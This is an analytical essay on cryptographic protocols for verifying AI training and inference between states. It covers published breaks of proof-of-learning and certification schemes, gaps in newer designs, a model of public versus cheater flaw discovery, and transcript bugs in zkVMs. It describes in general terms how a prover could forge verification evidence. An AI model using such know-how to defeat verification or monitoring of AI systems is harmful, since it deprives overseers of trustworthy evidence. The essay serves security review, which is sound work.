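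The certification schemes also appeared at good conferences, but checking their proofs would have revealed no errors, because the flaw was in what the proofs left out. Machine learning researchers had long known the underlying problem, that people can game a public benchmark. Luck and colleagues, who cite some of that work, call for closer communication between cryptographers, security researchers and machine learning researchers. One team found all the flaws in one study, so the times in the table are longer for the older schemes because more time passed before someone looked. The times do not show that some of the six schemes were harder to break than others.

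None of the failures in the table lies in a primitive or a proof system. This is only weak evidence that those layers are safe, since the four papers covered other parts of the protocols. The flaws they reported could be found by examining the protocols' assumptions closely, without any advance in cryptanalysis.

### Builders and breakers

Some of the same researchers have both designed and scrutinized these protocols. Nicolas Papernot, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, co-designed proof-of-learning, Confidential-PROFITT and Confidential-DPproof, then co-wrote the papers describing flaws in all three. Olive Franzese-McLaughlin, co-first author of the 2026 study, co-designed OATH, one of the three schemes that passed the study's test.

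The other two attack papers came from outside the original team. Zhang's team also suggested countermeasures, and Chang's also proposed a new scheme. This fits Heninger's advice to students to focus on constructions.

The overlap suggests that the pool of breakers is small. The four attack papers have 24 different authors. This is only a rough guide to the size of the pool, since the count misses some attacks and other people could certainly find such flaws. More people work on the subject in general. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts over 100 researchers and engineers at a May 2026 workshop on trustworthy evidence about AI systems. But their subjects ranged from zero-knowledge proofs to analog sensors, and someone who builds sensors may be no help in attacking a proof.

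The overlap also has a less worrying explanation. Designers already understand their own protocol, so they can attack it without the months of preparation that an outsider might need. In 2022 they did so thoroughly, and published a result that reflected badly on their own earlier work. The danger is that designers tend to bring the assumptions they built into a protocol to their attacks on it. Proof-of-learning's designers had tested several forgeries before publication, but outsiders produced the first one that worked.

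### Recent designs that still need analysis

New designs keep appearing, and some researchers openly acknowledge how much they have not proved. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues) proposed a way to check that a company answered a query with the model it promised. The method cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the computation.

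The prover commits to every intermediate value in the network. The verifier picks a random value in the output and checks that it follows from the values feeding into it, using the weights of the promised model. It then picks one of those earlier values at random and checks it the same way, continuing back to the input. Checking single values at random throughout the network worked less well, because a false answer often left traces only in the later layers.

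The security argument covers what Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness, which means that the verifier can detect a provider that substitutes a model that behaves substantially differently from the promised one. This would catch a company that secretly used a much cheaper model. The argument does not cover a provider that invents intermediate values to support an answer of its choice. The team conjectures that this is hard, and the few natural strategies they tested on an image classifier and on the language model Llama-2-7B all failed. But proof-of-learning also resisted the strategies its designers thought of, so people who want to disprove the conjecture still need to test it.

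In *Training Witnesses* (September 2026), Liu and Sharma returned to the problem of showing what data a model was trained on. Their system records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every training step and reruns a random selection of steps. On a 2-billion-parameter model, it slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. They criticise the approach that Choi and colleagues published three years earlier for often failing to detect extra data that the trainer did not declare.

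The paper proves a bound on the chance of cheating, but the proof assumes a cryptographically secure way of attesting that the recording program ran correctly, such as a zkVM. To save time, the implementation instead uses a deliberately obscured program that runs on the trainer's own computer, on the assumption that the trainer cannot imitate it, extract its code or alter it unnoticed. A cheater would probably attack this program first, and a reviewer who checked only the proof would not examine it.

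Liu and Sharma invite others to submit certified training runs to a public leaderboard. They are asking people to use the system rather than break it, but the leaderboard could still help expose faults because it gives people a reason to cheat. Cankaya asks for criticism more directly, to find faults on paper before anyone red-teams the architecture in a laboratory.

As with other obscure schemes, the lack of a published attack says little about these designs.

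### Amodo's assessment of the field

Amodo, a Sheffield engineering firm that builds verification hardware, maintains the Verification SITREP, a progress report on the field. The report covers the technologies needed to classify a data centre's activity by recomputing samples of its work. The startup Lucid summarised the report's grades in mid-2026 in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, which also announces Lucid's own testbed.

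According to Lucid, Amodo found significant progress on the algorithms but little on turning them into working systems. Amodo graded four areas as not on track: the security of the servers that redo the computation, the reporting of results, physical security and audits, and assurance that the devices tapping the network are correctly installed. Red-teaming of recomputation had not started.

Both firms have a commercial interest in saying that the field needs more work. Amodo's head, writing as tomsmilton, admits to "talking our own book" in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. But Amodo is building a recomputation system, so the low grades also apply to its own line of work. I know of no evidence that contradicts the grades.

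One reason nobody had started may be that there was little to attack. Amodo describes its recomputation system as a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which was published after leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026 to support verification tools. Zhang's team could attack proof-of-learning with just the paper and some GPUs, but a red team needs access to the equipment to test whether someone can bypass a network tap or tamper with a recomputation server, and very few people have that access.

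## How the amount of scrutiny changes the time before a flaw is found

The absence of a published attack is stronger evidence when more people have looked for one. How much stronger depends on how quickly experts find flaws. A simple model describes this relationship and gives the chance that a cheating prover finds a flaw before the public does.

### A constant discovery rate

Suppose that a protocol has one flaw, and that experts find it at a rate a per expert-year, i.e. per year of full-time work by a specialist able to find flaws in that design. If a is 0.1, one expert working alone would need ten years on average. If e experts work independently, the discovery rate is ae per year. The chance that the flaw is still unknown after t years is

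exp(−aet)

where exp is the exponential function, and the expected time to discovery is 1/(ae). Doubling the number of experts halves the wait. Only the total effort matters, so ten experts working for one year are as likely to find the flaw as one expert working for ten.

### The race against a cheater

A flaw can become known in two ways. In a public discovery, someone finds the flaw and publishes it. In a private discovery, someone who wants to cheat finds it and keeps it secret. If the cheater employs s experts who are as good as the public ones, the chance that the public finds the flaw first is

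ae/(ae + as) = e/(e + s)

The difficulty of the flaw cancels out, so only the two sides' relative effort matters. Economists use a similar ratio to model bug bounties. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) takes its ratio from an earlier model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang. In that version, the hackers' chances of being first add up to slightly more than one, because the formula leaves each hacker's own effort out of the total.

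The following example uses invented numbers. The flaw has a discovery rate of 0.1 per expert-year, and the cheater employs five experts.

| | Half an expert in public | Ten experts in public |
|---|---|---|
| Expected time until the public finds the flaw | 20 years | 1 year |
| Expected time until the cheater finds it | 2 years | 2 years |
| Chance that the public finds it first | 9% | 67% |
| Expected time the cheater can use it in secret | 18 years | 4 months |

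The last row is the chance that the cheater finds the flaw first, multiplied by the further time the public then needs to find it. That further time is still 1/(ae) because the discovery rate is constant. Twenty times as much public effort cuts the expected period of secret use by a factor of about 55, because the cheater is less likely to find the flaw first and has less time to use it if they do.

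Discovering a flaw in private does no damage until someone relies on the protocol. If states adopted this protocol three years after publication, and half an expert had been studying it in public, the flaw would have an 86% chance of remaining undiscovered by them until then. With ten experts, the chance would be 5%.

The odds are worse if the protocol has several flaws, since the cheater needs only one. The probability that the public finds each of three equally difficult flaws before the cheater does is (e/(e + s))³, which is 30% with ten public experts and less than 0.1% with half an expert.

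How hard a cheater searches for flaws may also depend on how hard the public searches. An exploit expected to last 20 years justifies a much bigger search than one expected to last a year. Governments already reason this way about software. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* discusses how the US government decides whether to disclose flaws it has found. If others rarely rediscover a flaw and it stays useful for long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose it. More public scrutiny might therefore discourage some private searching, although a state with a strong enough reason to cheat would search anyway.

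### What silence proves

Suppose that a verifier thinks there is a 50% chance that the protocol has a flaw, and then nobody publishes one for five years. If p is the initial probability, the new probability is

p·exp(−aet) / (p·exp(−aet) + 1 − p)

With half an expert looking, the probability of an undiscovered flaw falls only from 50% to 44%. With ten experts, it falls to 0.7%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 29 expert-years, which ten experts could do in three years and half an expert in 59.

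The cheater may also have found a flaw that nobody has reported publicly. In this example, the cheater's five experts have a 92% chance of finding an existing flaw within the five years. So if half an expert was looking in public and no flaw was reported, there is a 40% chance that the cheater now has a working exploit. With ten public experts, the chance is 0.6%.

These calculations assume that the verifier knows how many people looked. Suppose instead that it thinks it equally likely that ten experts searched for five years and that nobody did. Five years without a reported flaw then reduce the probability of a flaw only to 33%. It therefore helps when reviewers report how long they searched and what they tried, even if they found nothing.

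The result is also 33% if ten cryptographers definitely searched, but the flaw is equally likely to be in the cryptography or in a machine learning assumption that none of them could judge. Adding more cryptographers would barely reduce this figure, while adding one machine learning specialist could reduce it considerably.

### Flaws that differ in difficulty

Nobody knows in advance how hard a flaw is to find. If reviewers find the easy flaws first, a long search without success suggests that any remaining flaw is hard, so they are less likely to find it in the next year of work.

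A common way to represent this is to draw the discovery rate from a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. Let a now be the average rate and g the shape parameter, which is smaller when difficulty varies more. The chance that a flaw survives E expert-years of work is then

(1 + aE/g)^(−g)

When g is very large, all flaws are about equally hard to find and the formula approaches the constant-rate model. When g is 1, the formula becomes 1/(1 + aE). With an average rate of 0.1, half of the flaws are still undiscovered after 10 expert-years, a tenth after 90, and a hundredth after 990. The last few take so long to find that the mean time to discovery is infinite, as it is for any g of 1 or less.

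The median is more useful because a few extremely hard flaws do not affect it. With g = 1, the median is 10 expert-years, compared with 7 in the constant-rate model. Half of the flaws would therefore be public within 20 years with one expert looking half-time, and within one year with ten looking full-time.

If some flaws are harder to find than others, a long search by many experts that finds nothing is much less reassuring than it would be if all flaws were equally hard to find. After ten experts have searched for five years, a flaw has a 1 in 6 chance of remaining undetected, and the verifier's estimate of the chance that a flaw exists falls from 50% to 14%. With equally hard flaws, it would fall to 0.7%. By then the discovery rate has fallen to a sixth of its initial value. With half an expert, the estimate falls only to 44% in both cases, because so little work hardly separates easy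 flaws from hard ones.

A flaw that is harder to find slows volunteers and the cheater's team equally, so it changes the volunteers' chance of finding it first only if they give up sooner than the cheater's team.

### Sudden breaks

A new idea can also suddenly raise the rate at which flaws are found. SIKE, an encryption scheme built on isogenies, had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack on it in July 2022. They recovered a key for its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The underlying design dated from 2011, and the attack relied on a 1997 theorem that cryptographers had not previously used against it.

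SIKE was not neglected. If five experts (another invented figure) had worked on it throughout those 11 years, each with the 0.1 rate used above, the constant-rate model would have reduced a 50% chance of a flaw to 0.4%. The calculation fails because it treats each expert-year as an independent attempt, when all the experts lacked the same idea.

More reviewers help only somewhat with such breaks, since the new idea may come from people who have never heard of the protocol. But someone still has to apply the idea to the protocol. If a new technique raised the discovery rate to 2 per expert-year, a cheater with five experts would find the flaw in about five weeks on average, while public review amounting to half a full-time expert would take a year.

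### How quickly software flaws run out

There is much more evidence about flaws in software than about flaws in cryptographic designs, and most of it supports a falling discovery rate.

*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, by Brady, Anderson and Ball, addresses why a large system's failure rate falls more slowly with testing than a single bug's chance of survival. Under the constant-rate model, a single bug survives t random tests with probability exp(−εt), where ε is the share of tests that trigger it. But in large systems the chance that the next test fails falls only as k/t, where k is a constant, so doubling the testing only halves the failure rate. An earlier study had measured this pattern in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems.

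Brady and colleagues showed that it arises when a system has many bugs that vary widely in how hard they are to find. Suppose the number of bugs that affect between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 tests equals the number that affect between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and so on. After t tests, most bugs with ε well above 1/t are gone, and those with ε well below 1/t seldom appear, so most failures come from bugs with ε close to 1/t. The total number of bugs found grows with the logarithm of t, so each doubling of t reveals about as many new bugs as the previous one. This pattern corresponds to a gamma distribution with g close to zero, which suggests that an infinite mean can arise in real systems.

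Brady and colleagues also found that testing removes the fewest bugs consistent with passing the tests. Bugs survive outside the area that the testers concentrate on. In Brady and colleagues' experience, a team quickly reaches diminishing returns, but a new tester often finds several important bugs soon after taking over. This is a reason to have a verification protocol checked by reviewers with a different background instead of paying the same ones for longer.

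In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter traced 140 security flaws reported over 7.5 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritised security. Of these, 87 were already present in the first version they studied. The number of these old flaws reported fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Even so, it took at least 2.6 years to find half of them.

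Exponential models did not fit the OpenBSD data. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models, and only one fitted acceptably. In that model, the number of flaws found grows with the logarithm of time, much as in the work on reliability. The model implied that about a third of the original flaws remained after 7.5 years.

Two years earlier, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* had reached a more pessimistic result. Rescorla could not rule out from the data that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. A constant rate would suggest that the software has so many flaws that publishing one hardly makes it harder for an attacker to find another. Ozment and Schechter objected that the database behind this result did not reliably record when flaws had entered the software.

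A more important weakness of their own study here is that vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched, for how long or how skilled they were. Reports of old OpenBSD flaws halved, which may be because fewer flaws remained or because fewer people were looking. Discoveries are also not independent, since someone who finds a new type of flaw often finds several related ones. In a later dissertation, Ozment declined to fit a discovery model for this reason, but still found evidence of a falling rate.

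*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. The median flaw lasted 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 in Firefox, but a tenth of flaws lasted more than 7.3 years in OpenBSD and 4.2 years in Firefox. With a constant discovery rate, a tenth of flaws would last more than 3.3 times the median. In these data, a tenth lasted more than 5.6 times the median in OpenBSD and 5.0 times in Firefox, which corresponds to a g of about 2. The true spread is probably wider, because the data leave out flaws that nobody has found yet.

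Firefox has a much larger developer community, and Shi and colleagues suggest this is one reason its flaws do not last as long. That explanation fits the model, but Firefox also releases several test versions before each final one, and flaws in an operating system may be harder to find.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) gives more direct evidence that easy flaws are found first. In both Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, far more people reported flaws in stable releases than in development versions. Yet the chance that a second person would find the same flaw differed much less between the two. This is probably because the flaws left in stable releases are harder to find, as developers have already removed many of the easy ones. Differences in repair time could also affect the comparison, since a slower repair gives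 people more time to find the same flaw.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Comparing how quickly flaws are found publicly and privately is harder because people who keep flaws secret rarely share their records. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) is an exception. It uses data on 207 exploits that the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, obtained from a private group. RAND considered the group a reasonable stand-in for a government's hackers.

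The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within 1.5 years, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5. In a typical year, outsiders found and published 5.7% of the flaws the group held. Once the group had a flaw, developing the exploit took a month or less in over 70% of cases.

These lifetimes are also more spread out than a constant rate would produce. Three quarters of the flaws took 6.3 times as long to become public as the first quarter did, compared with 4.8 times under a constant rate and 9 times with g = 1. That again suggests a g of about 2 for this collection. But a private team finds easy flaws more often than hard ones, so its collection contains too few hard flaws. If the team found only a small share of the software's flaws, this bias raises the collection's g by 1, so g for all the software's flaws might be closer to 1.

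*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates of rediscovery. At least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of the 2,679 flaws studied, which came from four software projects and were mostly of high or critical severity. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

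The two studies measure different things. Herr and colleagues counted cases in which two parties reported the same flaw to the developer before a repair became public, whereas RAND measured how often outsiders published a flaw that one private group already knew about. A skilled team had also chosen the flaws in the RAND study for use, and people seem to find the most serious flaws least often. Herr and colleagues cite figures from Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, showing that people rediscovered 17% of the most severe flaws but 28% of those one level below.

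Both kinds of data have gaps. A second discoverer has little reason to report a flaw once a repair is available, so the count of duplicate reports is probably too low. But some people may have found the same flaw by following one another's work, which would make independent discovery look more common than it is. Ablon warns that RAND's results apply only to similar collections, and would have preferred to compare several private collections to see how often two secret teams hold the same flaw. For a verifier, however, the time until a secret flaw becomes public matters more. For these exploits it was nearly seven years, even though many targeted widely used products from companies such as Microsoft and Apple.

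### Why the numbers transfer poorly to cryptographic designs

RAND's 5.7% is not a reliable estimate of the annual chance that the public finds a cheater's exploit, because the figure depends on how many people were looking, which nobody recorded. The chance could be far lower for a protocol with the equivalent of only half an expert studying it, and higher for one with a simple, obvious flaw.

The closest match in the software data is OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. Herr and colleagues found independent duplicate reports for only 2 of its 57 flaws, or 3.5%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 12%, a range that includes the figure for Chrome. The project's records were also incomplete. They list only one discoverer for Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in the code for years when two teams found it within days of each other. Most of the 57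 flaws were errors in the program rather than in a cryptographic design.

People also use different methods to find software bugs and specification gaps. Google's automated tools feed random data to Chrome until it crashes, and Herr and colleagues count the bugs these tools find as discoveries. A specification gap does not make a protocol crash, so random testing would not have revealed the flaws in the certification schemes.

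A large program contains hundreds of flaws, so researchers can observe how quickly they disappear, but a protocol may contain only one or two. Brady and colleagues expect the k/t pattern only in large systems, and an exponential decline in systems with few defects. For a single protocol, the gamma distribution therefore has a different meaning and describes the verifier's uncertainty about how hard the flaw is to find. The software data can do little to reduce that uncertainty.

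Public and private experts may also differ in skill. Herr and colleagues mention a common belief that the US National Security Agency relies heavily on mathematics to find flaws. If so, its collection of flaws might include unusually many cryptographic ones. If a cheater's experts are three times as productive as the public's, ten public experts competing with five of the cheater's would find the flaw first 40% of the time instead of 67%.

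Some evidence from cryptography suggests that easy breaks come first. Bernstein and Lange (2020), in *Crypto horror stories*, count 69 submissions to NIST's post-quantum competition, of which researchers had attacked 8 by the end of 2017, some within days. According to a talk at the hacker congress 35C3 (2018), researchers had attacked at least 22 by late December 2018. That is 8 in the first weeks and about 14 more over the next year. Not all of the attacks were fatal, and the count may also have slowed because some of the remaining schemes had no flaw to find.

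Nobody seems to have measured how many flaws are found in cryptographic designs per expert-year. That would require the date of each discovery and the total effort spent looking, including effort that found nothing. Bounty programmes, such as the one for the hash function Poseidon, provide some of the dates but do not record how long unsuccessful participants worked.

AI searches could make effort easier to measure, since each attempt has a recorded price. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts at each of six known software bugs. The most successful, GPT-5.5, identified the intended bug in 5 of 18 attempts and found three of the six at least once. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5, and the bugs were again in programs rather than protocols. Still, repeating such a test on flawed protocols would give an estimate of *a* for a given model.

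The record of AI verification protocols so far allows only a crude estimate of how much scrutiny they get. Luck and colleagues found flaws in six of nine certification schemes, and those flaws had lasted about three and a half years on average. Suppose, as a guess, that the study took five expert-years. If the team had to work out each flaw separately, finding a flaw took a little over half an expert-year. A flaw that lasted three and a half years would then imply that each scheme got the equivalent of about a sixth of an expert working full time. If the team instead needed all five expert-years to find a single idea that applied to all six schemes, the estimate rises to about one and a half experts.

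## Building on components that others already scrutinise

If only one or two experts are likely to study a protocol, its designers should build it as far as possible from primitives and proof systems that many other people depend on, so that those experts need to examine only the new parts.

Suppose a protocol has six components and one full-time reviewer. If all six are new, the reviewer can spend two months a year on each. If four come from widely used software, the reviewer can spend six months on each of the other two and, under the constant-rate model, finds flaws in them three times as fast. The four borrowed components also get much more scrutiny than the protocol could attract by itself.

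### What the June 2026 design borrows

In their design for verifying training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues follow this strategy only in part.

| Component | Who else relies on it | Work left for the protocol's own reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256, which hashes the network traffic | Much of the internet | Checking how the protocol uses it |
| Poseidon, which hashes the intermediate results of training | Blockchains that use zero-knowledge proofs | Checking how the protocol uses it, and whether others still study it |
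| RISC Zero, the virtual machine that produces the proofs | Blockchain developers | Checking how it connects to the eight added circuits |
| Floating-point circuits | Nobody | Everything |
| The order of commitments and challenges | Nobody, though the pattern is common | Everything |
| The mapping from network traffic to numbers in the model | Nobody | Everything |

RISC Zero gets outside attention because Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, plans to rely on zkVMs. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) presents a tool that runs the same program on six zkVMs, including RISC Zero, and on a simulator, then reports any important disagreement. A verification protocol built on RISC Zero benefits from this testing for free. But the tool cannot compare the floating-point circuits across machines, because the other five zkVMs do not have them.

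The two hash functions have very different histories. Cryptographers have studied SHA-256 for 25 years, while Poseidon dates from 2019.

### Why Poseidon was attractive

Most proof systems express a computation as equations (constraints) between whole numbers modulo a large prime. SHA-256 fits this badly because it shifts and combines individual bits, so the prover has to split every 32-bit word into bits and write equations for each (Ivezic, 2026, *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*). The hash function Poseidon needs far fewer equations because it works on the large numbers directly, repeatedly raising them to a small power and mixing them. By the estimates in the June 2026 design, one compression (a call to the hash function's core) takes about 75 constraints with Poseidon and 7,500 with SHA-256.

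Outside a proof, however, hashes like Poseidon are often orders of magnitude slower than standard ones on ordinary hardware (Sheybani, Gong and colleagues, 2025).

The simple algebra that makes the hash function Poseidon efficient to prove also gives attackers simple equations to solve. A16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* points out that most deployed hash-based proof systems rely on functions like Poseidon, whose cryptanalysis is much less mature than that of standard hashes. The firm is promoting a rival kind of proof based on lattices, but people who work on hash-based proofs make the same criticism.

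### Ethereum's change of hash function

Ethereum's developers wanted Poseidon for signatures that resist quantum computers. Checking one of the proposed signatures takes about 160 hashes, and Ivezic estimates the network would have to prove roughly 374,000 hashes per second. When the developers made their plans, proof systems could not handle that many ordinary hashes. The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that funds the blockchain's development, therefore spent nearly two years paying for research and bounties to build confidence in Poseidon.

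Meanwhile, other researchers made ordinary hashes faster to prove. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) describes a proof system whose basic arithmetic works on bits, which suits standard hashes. It proves SHA-256 eight to nine times as fast as Binius64, the previous record holder. *BinarySpartan* (Setty, August 2026) reports a system that matches or exceeds Flock's peak speeds. Both teams measured their systems on an Apple M4 Max laptop processor.

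| Hash function | Flock, one core (per second) | BinarySpartan, twelve cores (per second) |
|---|---|---|
| BLAKE3 | 82,100 | 872,000 |
| SHA-256 | 42,100 | 401,000 |
| Keccak | 30,700 | 287,000 |

Proving a SHA-256 hash with Flock still takes about 170 times as long as computing it, but that is fast enough for Ethereum. The ratio would be higher if the comparison used the processor's dedicated hashing instructions.

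On August 13, 2026, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Foundation, announced that it was abandoning Poseidon for Ethereum's base layer and moving to SHA or BLAKE, both conventional hash families. According to Ivezic, nobody had published a practical break of Poseidon with the recommended parameters. Researchers had found partial collisions and attacked versions with fewer rounds, as the Foundation had asked them to. They had also found that Poseidon2, a faster successor, had problems that might have required extra rounds. But they still had no reliable way to estimate how much computation an attack on the full function would take. Ethereum no longer needed that estimate once conventional hashes became efficient enough to use.

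Ethereum Foundation researchers made a more specific recommendation on November 24, choosing Keccak-256, a close relative of the SHA-3 standard, which Ethereum already uses elsewhere (Danga, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*). "We want the largest public body of cryptanalysis", they wrote. They rejected BLAKE3, although it is faster to prove, because few people had analysed it and it has only seven rounds. Ethereum has not yet adopted the change.

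### Whether the June 2026 design could also drop Poseidon

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that any hash function that takes little computation to prove could replace Poseidon. They suggest Poseidon2 and Reinforced Concrete, which are also new. Replacing Poseidon with SHA-256 would increase confidence more, but the computation required depends on how much data the proof has to hash.

The paper's budget allows for six Merkle paths per sampled number. For those paths alone, SHA-256 would add about 3% to the proof of a full training step. But most of the sampled numbers are sums of thousands of products, and the checker also has to tie the inputs of those products to the commitments. A 64-byte SHA-256 block holds the inputs to 16 products, so hashing them would take about 470 constraints per product, compared with 5 to 10 with Poseidon. The multiplication and addition take 90. If the checker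 had to hash every input separately, switching to SHA-256 would make a full-step proof take roughly four times as long.

The newer proof systems could remove most of this overhead. The design assumes that a GPU proves a million constraints per second, or about 133 SHA-256 compressions. A full step would need roughly 12 billion compressions, which the 1,024 GPUs in the paper's example would take about a day to prove. At the speed Setty measured, one laptop could prove them in about eight hours.

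That comparison makes the new systems look better than they are. Flock is a research prototype that proves many copies of one fixed circuit, so someone would have to connect its proofs to the proofs of the arithmetic. The combined proof would also have to hide the model's weights, which a fast proof does not do automatically. Rothblum, one of Flock's designers, is exploring how to build its ideas into SP1, a general-purpose zkVM. If that works, a verification protocol could reuse the combined system.

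Moving to such a system would still create new work. Rothblum warns that a hash like Poseidon takes little compute to prove only in proof systems that use the arithmetic it was designed for, so choosing it commits a design to that arithmetic. The floating-point circuits in the June 2026 design are written for the same arithmetic. Rounding might suit the newer systems well because it consists largely of operations on bits, but specialists would have to write and review the floating-point circuits again.

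### What happens when the industry moves on

Ethereum's decision helps a verification protocol that uses Keccak or SHA-256 and makes Poseidon a riskier choice. The Quantum Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Elevates Post-Quantum Security to Top Strategic Priority* (2026) reported that the Foundation was promoting a $1 million prize to strengthen Poseidon in January 2026. By August the Foundation had paused its main bounty, which was due to run until 2029.

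The work already done on Poseidon still counts as evidence, but future discoveries may come more slowly. Suppose that ten public experts had been studying it and only one remains, while a government that wants to cheat employs five. If each expert is equally likely to find a given flaw first, the chance that the public finds it before the government falls from 67% to 17%. These numbers are invented, and the real decline may be smaller, because many existing blockchain systems still use Poseidon and have money at stake. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to have a deployable proof of concept in about mid-2029, and the Foundation aims to make Ethereum quantum-resistant by the same year. Their protocol might therefore enter service just as Ethereum, the most important other user of Poseidon, stops using it.

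Designers can prepare by making the hash function easy to replace. Ivezic credits Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, with resisting pressure to build Poseidon into Ethereum itself, where every program could call it. Other blockchains did build it in, which will make it harder to remove. States that rely on a verification protocol would need to agree in advance on who can order a replacement, since one of them might object to an upgrade to preserve its own secret exploit.

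Even a popular component can fail, and its failure affects all its users at once. On December 6, 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that a cryptographic system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash was vulnerable to attack with today's computers, though Ethereum itself was safe. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the Foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds. A verifier that has already accepted a false claim about a training run has no equivalent remedy.

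Shared software also passes on its bugs. Auditors had examined SP1, but it still inherited a flaw from Plonky3, a library that several proof systems use. Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that projects using SP1 then had to adopt the repaired version. A verification protocol needs someone to watch for announcements of such flaws and install the repairs, even if its developers never review the borrowed code themselves.

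### How sound parts can make an unsound whole

A simple example shows how secure components can fail when someone joins them incorrectly. Suppose that a prover has to show that two numbers, a and b, are both zero. To save work, the verifier picks a random number r and checks only that

a + rb = 0

If the prover has to fix a and b before it learns r, a false claim almost never passes, because at most one value of r would satisfy the equation. If the prover learns r first, it can satisfy the equation by choosing any b and setting a to −rb.

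In an interactive protocol, the verifier waits for a and b before it sends r. Most practical proofs have no live verifier, so the prover hashes everything it has sent so far (the transcript) and uses the result as r. This technique, the Fiat–Shamir transform, is secure only if the transcript already contains every value that the later check depends on.

In March 2026, Himanshu Sheoran and Valter Wik of the security firm OtterSec reported in *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) that six proof systems had broken this rule: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. Each left some value out of the transcript, so a dishonest prover could adjust that value after seeing the challenge. The prover could then "prove" impossible statements, such as a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, without breaking any of the underlying cryptography. The repairs took one or two lines of code. Four teams made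 them within a week of hearing about the problem, while the other two took about three and four months.

OtterSec gives several reasons why independent teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe the interactive version of a protocol and leave out the instructions for the transcript. In layered software, the developers of each layer may assume that another layer records the value. Every extra hash takes time, which gives developers a reason to omit values that seem harmless. Ordinary tests do not reveal the error because they use an honest prover, and random changes to a proof are very unlikely to produce a successful forgery.

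More rigorous work on the individual parts does not solve this. Singh (2026), in *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)*, found three bugs in the transcript code of an Ethereum project whose circuits had computer-checked proofs of correctness. One of them let a prover reuse an old proof for a different claim. In an audit of the Airbender zkVM, Veridise (2026) found another transcript error and a verifier that did not ensure that successive proofs used the same challenges.

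The June 2026 design gives its builders many chances to make mistakes similar to those in OtterSec's six systems, although RISC Zero is not one of the six. Each of the eight added circuits handles values supplied by the prover. The design also proves the layers of the network separately, checks that each layer's output has the same hash as the next layer's input, and folds the proofs into one. Reviewers of the original RISC Zero could not have checked these connections, which exist only in the modified version. People who audit blockchain proofs commonly have the necessary skill, so the builders of a verification protocol can look for reviewers among them even when they cannot reuse those auditors' past work.

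### What nobody else will review

Blockchain developers have no use for the floating-point circuits. All participants in a blockchain must reach exactly the same result, so they avoid floating-point arithmetic. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, earlier proof systems for AI do not need such circuits either, because they first convert models to whole-number arithmetic.

Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi3 each need their own version of the circuits, partly because the chips handle extremely small values differently. Reviewers cannot check a version by trying every case. A computer can check all 65,536 entries in the table for an activation function, but a single multiply-and-add takes two 16-bit numbers and a 32-bit running total. That gives 2^64 possible inputs, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second. Such tests would also show only that the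 circuit accepts correct answers, while soundness requires it to reject every wrong one.

Prominent cryptographers, including Shafi Goldwasser and Justin Thaler, have worked on proofs that tolerate small approximation errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope this work will lead to a way of checking floating-point matrix multiplication that takes less computation. The work could attract theorists to the subject, but they are unlikely to check how a particular chip rounds its results.

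The mapping from network traffic to tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights and intermediate results, is even more specialised. Nvidia's NCCL library controls how GPUs divide tensors into messages. The byte layout depends on settings such as the buffer size, and Nvidia does not offer it as a stable public interface. The messages may also contain partial sums that match no piece of a finished tensor. Programmers seldom need to know any of this because the library reassembles the data at the other end. Only a verifier watching the cable has to work out which bytes represent which numbers without trusting the prover's software. An ambiguity in the mapping could let a prover match the same traffic to a false record.

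The design could use a modified version of NCCL, an extra program between NCCL and the network card, or an official "verifiable" mode from Nvidia. The official mode would benefit most from others' scrutiny, because Nvidia's engineers would maintain and test it. But Nvidia would have to agree, and its engineers would normally test for reliability rather than for attempts to cheat on a treaty.

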